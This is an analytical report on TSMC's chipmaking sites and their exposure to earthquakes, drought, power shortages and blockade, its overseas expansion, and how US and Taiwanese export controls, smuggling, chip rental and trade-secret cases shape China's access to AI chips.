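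TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough upper limit on how much its newest production in Hsinchu contributes to revenue. TSMC earned $46.7 billion that quarter, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that 8% of wafer revenue came from 2nm, 33% from 3nm, 28% from 5nm and 10% from 7nm. If every 2nm wafer came from Baoshan, the Hsinchu area's share from the newest node would be 8%, compared with 61% from 3nm and 5nm, which TSMC makes mostly in Tainan. Baoshan's actual share is lower because Kaohsiung also makes 2nm wafers. The older Hsinchu fabs add some revenue, but they don't make leading AI accelerators.

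High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue that quarter. The category includes chips for personal computers and games consoles as well as AI chips, although people sometimes treat it as TSMC's AI business.

Baoshan will matter more as 2nm grows. The 2nm node made up only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter, and Wei expects annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that put total capacity at 90,000 wafers a month for 2nm and 180,000 for 3nm at the end of 2026. That would make 2nm a third of the capacity of the two newest nodes. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides 2nm between Baoshan and Kaohsiung.

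The southern science park had nearly 60% more revenue than Hsinchu's in the first half of 2026, which also suggests that more chips are made in the south. But both totals include many other companies, so they are only a loose guide to where TSMC makes its chips.

### What TSMC would lose with its Hsinchu engineers

Much of TSMC's work in Hsinchu is on chips it will sell in several years, which current revenue doesn't reflect. The company spent NT$246 billion on research and development in 2025, up from NT$204 billion in 2024. Its central teams develop new processes and packaging methods, and their main base is the Global R&D Center, which opened in Hsinchu in 2023. Engineers at each fab improve the processes already running there.

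The first two phases of Fab 20 are near the research centre (Shilov, 2026, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*). TSMC chose the location deliberately. Wei said in April that the company gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because production and research teams have to work closely together while output is growing. A new process rarely works well at first, and the people who developed it are best placed to find out why.

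If TSMC lost contact with its Hsinchu staff, Tainan could probably keep making 3nm and 5nm chips, because it has its own engineers and years of experience with both nodes. Kaohsiung's 2nm fab would be more vulnerable. The greatest damage would be to A14, the 1.4nm process due to enter volume production in 2028. TSMC says that developing such a process, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years, so a new team starting from nothing couldn't meet that date.

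Earthquake damage to the research buildings would be much less serious than losing the people who work in them. Engineers could work from Tainan, less than two hours away by high-speed train, though they would not have their specialised equipment. A war or occupation could remove the staff as well, making the loss far larger than one would expect from Hsinchu's share of revenue.

### Earthquakes, drought and power cuts

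Hsinchu is not a single point of failure for today's AI chips, although writers often describe it, TSMC or Taiwan that way. The engineering term means a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. Tainan comes closer because its fabs make chips on both of the process nodes that most accelerators use. But some failures would affect all of TSMC's sites in Taiwan, however far apart they are.

Distant failures can stop chip production in Hsinchu. In September 1999, an earthquake with a magnitude of about 7.6 struck central Taiwan and knocked out a major substation there that carried electricity north. Fabs in Hsinchu stopped for several days, mostly for lack of power.

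TSMC has coped better with recent earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off the east coast in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its fab equipment working again within ten hours. A smaller earthquake in January 2025 struck much closer to Tainan and ruined wafers in production. TSMC estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion, less than 1% of that quarter's revenue. Neither earthquake damaged a leading fab badly enough to close it for months.

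Water is more of a local problem, because Hsinchu depends on the Touqian River and two small reservoirs at Baoshan, which typhoons normally refill. In 2020 no typhoon made landfall in Taiwan, for the first time in 56 years, and by the spring of 2021 the larger reservoir was less than a tenth full. The government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland and ordered factories to use less water. TSMC brought in water by tanker and kept its fabs running.

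A new pipeline from Taoyuan, which could carry about 200,000 tonnes a day, opened just in time to help. The government has since planned a 100,000-tonne-a-day desalination plant in Hsinchu, due in 2028, and has expanded water recycling for industry. These measures should make a local shortage easier to manage, but they will help less in a drought across western Taiwan, such as the one in 2021, which also emptied reservoirs in Taichung and the south.

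Electricity is the clearest island-wide risk. TSMC used about 9% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and its newer fabs need more because EUV machines use so much power. All its Taiwanese sites share one grid, which is not connected to any other country's. Taiwan closed its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025, and gas now generates close to half of its electricity. Nearly all of that gas arrives by ship as a liquid.

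In April 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East that threatened gas shipments, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas until at least the end of May. The company expected no disruption soon and had its own stocks of helium, hydrogen and other materials. But secured supply includes cargoes that have not yet arrived. The law has required only 11 days' worth of gas in storage, and this is due to rise to 14 in 2027. If a blockade stopped the ships, Taiwan would have to ration electricity within weeks, and moving production from Hsinchu to Kaohsiung would not help. Other fuels and rationing could keep some fabs running longer, but fabs need steady power because even a short interruption can ruin the wafers inside.

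### Factories abroad

Only production outside Taiwan protects against an island-wide failure. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making 4nm chips in volume in late 2024. The second is built and should start 3nm production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. TSMC began building a third in 2025. In July 2026 it raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei said this would pay for at least four more plants, including packaging, but gave no firm schedule.

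TSMC's Arizona business has done better than many people expected. It made a profit of NT$16.1 billion in 2025 after losing NT$14.3 billion the year before, while the Kumamoto fab lost NT$9.8 billion, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Production abroad still costs more, and TSMC expects overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026 and 3 to 4 points in the next few years.

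Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was also assessing sites in Texas. The company is talking to Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, about using some of its capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared plant.

Despite its expansion abroad, TSMC is still building mostly in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six elsewhere. They include another 3nm fab in Tainan, which should begin production in the first half of 2028 (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026). The plan spreads TSMC's work across more of the island but leaves most of the new capacity exposed to a blockade.

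The American government wants a much larger shift. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the United States itself make half of the chips it needed from Taiwan. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the idea. The trade agreement of January 2026 relies more on incentives. It includes the investment and credit that Taiwan promised, and it lets Taiwanese companies building American fabs import chips free of the special semiconductor tariffs, up to a quota that depends on how much capacity they build.

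Taiwan's "N-2" policy also says overseas fabs should be at least two generations behind the newest process at home. How much this restricts TSMC depends on what counts as a generation. When Arizona starts making 3nm chips in 2027, A14, the generation after 2nm, will still be a year from volume production. Arizona will then be only one full generation behind Taiwan, unless officials count A16 as a separate generation. TSMC puts A16, which delivers power through the back of the chip, in the 2nm family. The policy therefore seems more likely to delay the newest node's move abroad than to prevent large-scale production there. TSMC says its next American fabs will make 2nm and newer chips.

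### How much others could replace

If only the Hsinchu area stopped producing chips, most production of today's AI accelerators could continue. TSMC would lose Baoshan's share of 2nm output, and Kaohsiung couldn't make up for it quickly, because customers already want more than TSMC can produce. Going by Fab 20 at Baoshan, a new fab might take about three years, if the engineers and equipment were available. Construction of Fab 20 began in October 2022 and the first equipment arrived in March 2024, according to a timeline on the industry forum SemiWiki, and TSMC started 2nm volume production at the end of 2025.

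Losing all of Taiwan would be far worse, because TSMC's Arizona site, with only its first fab running, can probably replace about 5% of the company's advanced wafers today. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. By mid-2027 it reportedly plans to make 110,000 2nm wafers and 210,000 3nm wafers a month. The two Arizona fabs at full output would equal about 16% of that, or perhaps 10% if 5nm wafers were counted too. They are unlikely to reach full output before 2028.

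The share should rise in the 2030s. In 2025, before it announced the extra $100 billion, TSMC said that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and newer nodes. Samsung and Intel could add to this, but if Wei is right that switching takes five years, a customer who began now would not get large volumes until about 2031. Companies already testing Samsung's or Intel's processes could move sooner.

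These estimates count wafers, but finished accelerators also need packaging. 정 reports a possible plan to raise CoWoS packaging capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. The two packaging plants that TSMC had planned for Arizona by 2025 are not yet in production. Many of Arizona's wafers will therefore still depend on Taiwan for packaging until those plants open or Intel and other packaging firms can take on much more of the work.

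## Whether China can obtain the chips and the know-how anyway

Chinese companies have obtained large numbers of TSMC-made AI chips, some legally and some illegally, since the United States began restricting exports of them in 2022. They have found it much harder to learn to make such chips themselves.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

American law applies when a Chinese company orders a chip from TSMC, even if the company doesn't deal with any American firm. TSMC's fabs use etching and inspection machines from American makers such as Applied Materials and KLA, and its customers design their chips with American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims control over goods made abroad with certain American technology, or in a factory whose major equipment depends on it, and almost all advanced chips are made that way.

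Whether the chip then needs an export licence depends on the buyer and on how powerful the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of firms that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. It listed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip design company, in 2019. In 2020 it extended the direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

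BIS added the test of processing power in October 2022. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, as have some less powerful chips with high performance for their size.

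These are the main rules, all still in force in December 2026 as later ones have amended them:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for powerful AI chips, and for equipment going to advanced Chinese fabs |
| October 2023 | Tighter performance limits and warning signs for foundries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Foundries must presume that chips at 16nm and below are restricted |
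| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some AI chips that BIS had normally refused to license |
| November 2026 | Fewer exemptions for Chinese designers, and limits on renting chips abroad |

A foundry can't easily tell how powerful a finished chip will be, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Contracts may stop the foundry from studying a customer's design, and the design file wouldn't give a definite answer anyway. In its 2023 guidance, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a designer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

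The January 2025 rule therefore put the burden of proof on the foundry and its customer. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could vouch for the chip, the foundry could package the chip outside China and check its transistor count, or an approved packaging company could check the count.

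In November 2026 a BIS rule narrowed these options for Chinese designers. Until it took effect, some Chinese AI chip designers were using TSMC's 7nm process. TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). These customers can generally still order 28nm and 40nm chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, shareholders and shipping routes. The rule may also catch ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026).

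The controls also apply to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, which need licences for powerful chips wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But a broader rule on affiliates of firms on the Entity List and similar lists is suspended until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

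Taiwan has its own export controls. In June 2025 its trade authority added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to a list of buyers that Taiwanese exporters can supply only with a permit. This changed little for TSMC, which American law already barred from supplying Huawei, but had more effect on Taiwanese firms that sell materials to Chinese chipmakers or build plants for them. A year later Taiwan was considering controls on AI chip sales to all mainland customers, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not then a crime in Taiwan.

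### The Sophgo chips

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found that TSMC had made the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the Commerce Department. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

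Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei, and nobody has published a full account of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had alerted the authorities itself. It also pointed out that a foundry has limited knowledge of where its chips end up.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated the number of dies at more than two million, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated almost three million. Huawei's later 910C accelerator combines two dies, so this would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators, before allowing for packaging faults.

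Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because American law allows fines of up to twice the value of sales that violate export controls. Neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC appears to have announced a penalty since then.

### Smuggling, renting and licensed sales

Smugglers usually move whole servers rather than loose chips. A company in a third country orders the servers, saying they are for a local data centre, and they then go on to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

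Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export controls. Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips but has found no proof, and that the Justice Department has its own inquiry. Huang was less forthcoming in a closed interview with House investigators that week. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

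Huang's admission doesn't establish how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide mostly because little is known about the smuggling, but court cases show that the trade is substantial. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s.

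Legal sales were probably at least as important that year. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits, and analysts expected it to sell about a million in China in 2024. Each H20 has only about 15% of the raw computing power of an H100, so a million would equal roughly 150,000 H100s. That is close to the middle estimate for smuggling, although the H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished AI models than this comparison suggests.

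The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips more powerful than the H20, including the H200 but not Blackwell. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also show that the order won't take foundry capacity from American customers, which in practice means capacity at TSMC.

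An American licence doesn't guarantee a sale. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, partly to protect demand for Huawei's chips.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. At the hearing, Senator Tim Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

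Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit for a data centre, or a linked group of them, at 12 million on BIS's performance scale, or about 750 H200s. A Chinese developer could still rent a useful number of chips from each of several unconnected operators. Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

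### Trade secrets and recruitment

Taiwan created an offence of economic espionage when it amended its National Security Act in 2022. Anyone who steals trade secrets in a "national core key technology" for China or another foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. Obtaining such secrets for use abroad carries three to ten years, even if no foreign government is involved. The government's list of core technologies includes chipmaking processes at 14nm and below.

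The best-known prosecution under the Act involves Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and has nothing to do with China. Tokyo Electron wanted to supply more machines for TSMC's 2nm process, and Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to its Taiwanese subsidiary. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), Chen Li-ming began getting former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops in August 2023, and photographed the screens. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed passwords from colleagues who didn't know how they would be used and sent Chen Li-ming more pictures.

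In April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. Two other TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, received three and two years and did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that a Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence. Tokyo Electron had dismissed Chen Li-ming and said its own investigation found no sign that the information had reached third parties.

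Lo Wei-jen's move to Intel doesn't concern China either. Lo, a senior vice-president who had helped develop several generations of TSMC's processes, retired in July 2025 and joined Intel that autumn. TSMC sued him in November, alleging that he was highly likely to use or disclose its secrets, and prosecutors searched his homes two days later. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations. No verdict is known.

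Liang Mong-song left a senior research job at TSMC in 2009, taught in South Korea and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. The case was civil, and no court convicted him of a crime. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which began making 14nm chips in volume in 2019 and had a basic 7nm process by 2022.

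In July 2026, prosecutors made a more direct allegation of spying for China, indicting a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. The case grew out of an inquiry into a suspected espionage network with links to the Chinese military, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026). An indictment is only an accusation, and it is hard to tell from the number of documents how much China learned.

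Chinese companies may gain more know-how through covert recruitment. Chinese chip companies need Taiwan's permission to operate on the island, so some allegedly hide their ownership. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. It accused SMIC of setting up a Taiwanese business through a company in Samoa so that the investment would not look Chinese. In 2021 prosecutors investigated two firms that Bitmain had allegedly set up to hire Taiwanese engineers for AI chip work.

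### Why copying a process is hard

Making a chip takes more than a thousand steps, and engineers adjust each one to suit particular machines and materials. Someone with a photograph of a recipe might learn the right temperature for one step, but not what to do when that temperature works in one machine and ruins wafers in another of the same model. Even with RCA's full cooperation, its Taiwanese licensees needed up to a year of training in its plants.

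SMIC has already tried to catch up faster by getting know-how from TSMC. TSMC sued it in 2003, alleging that it had hired more than a hundred TSMC employees and asked some to bring documents with them. SMIC paid $175 million to settle in 2005. After a California jury found against it in a second dispute in 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its own shares. SMIC was still years behind TSMC by then.

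Liang got further without relying on documents. He had spent decades learning which approaches fail, and he joined a company that already had fabs, trained staff and a large budget. SMIC still can't simply repeat what TSMC did, because it has no access to ASML's EUV machines. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which adds steps and spoils more chips. TSMC's 2nm files would therefore be less useful to SMIC than to a rival with EUV machines, such as Intel or Samsung.

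SMIC has continued to improve anyway. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a new Huawei phone processor used a SMIC process roughly comparable to 5nm, though much less dense than TSMC's 5nm process. Huawei makes up for weaker AI chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910C accelerators and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-processor Blackwell system but uses almost four times as much electricity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. China has plenty of electricity, so the supply of chips is the more serious limit.

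Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei hoped to have up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, including some already in stock. The two to three million dies that TSMC made for Sophgo would exceed that supply. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. These were forecasts, and McGuire supports tighter controls, but even a figure several times higher would leave a large gap. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei.

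### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

The smuggling is evidence that the controls slow China down. People would not risk prison to import Nvidia's chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones. Chinese AI chip designers also would not have kept using TSMC's 7nm process into November 2026 if SMIC had offered an equally good and plentiful alternative.

Critics such as Huang argue that the controls give Chinese companies a protected home market where they can catch up. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but the mechanism is plausible. Before 2020 Huawei could buy from TSMC, so it had little reason to help SMIC solve its problems. Now that it can't, it has to help, and Chinese fabs have a similar reason to try Chinese machines they would once have rejected. Chinese officials also present the controls as futile. When Taiwan was considering its wider curbs, a spokesperson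 in Beijing said the curbs would damage the island's industry while the mainland continued to make breakthroughs, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026).

China's government was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the American export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips. The controls probably did more to change what Chinese companies bought than what their government wanted. They can slow China for years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry. The disagreement is largely about whether the delay is worth that result.

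Beijing may now add restrictions of its own. A proposal to keep Chinese companies from using overseas foundries was still under consideration in July 2026, according to Shilov (2026) in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*. By October the government had proposed technology export rules that covered chip design, DIGITIMES reported in *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A ban on foreign foundries would have hurt Chinese designers badly while TSMC still made 7nm chips for them. It would hurt them much less now that the United States has cut off most of that access. Under either government's rules, the same orders would go to SMIC.

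This weakens but doesn't remove the part of the silicon shield that depends on China's fear of losing TSMC. TSMC makes the H200s that China can buy under licence, the chips it rents abroad and the chips smugglers bring in, so a war that stopped TSMC's fabs would also cut off new supplies of these.
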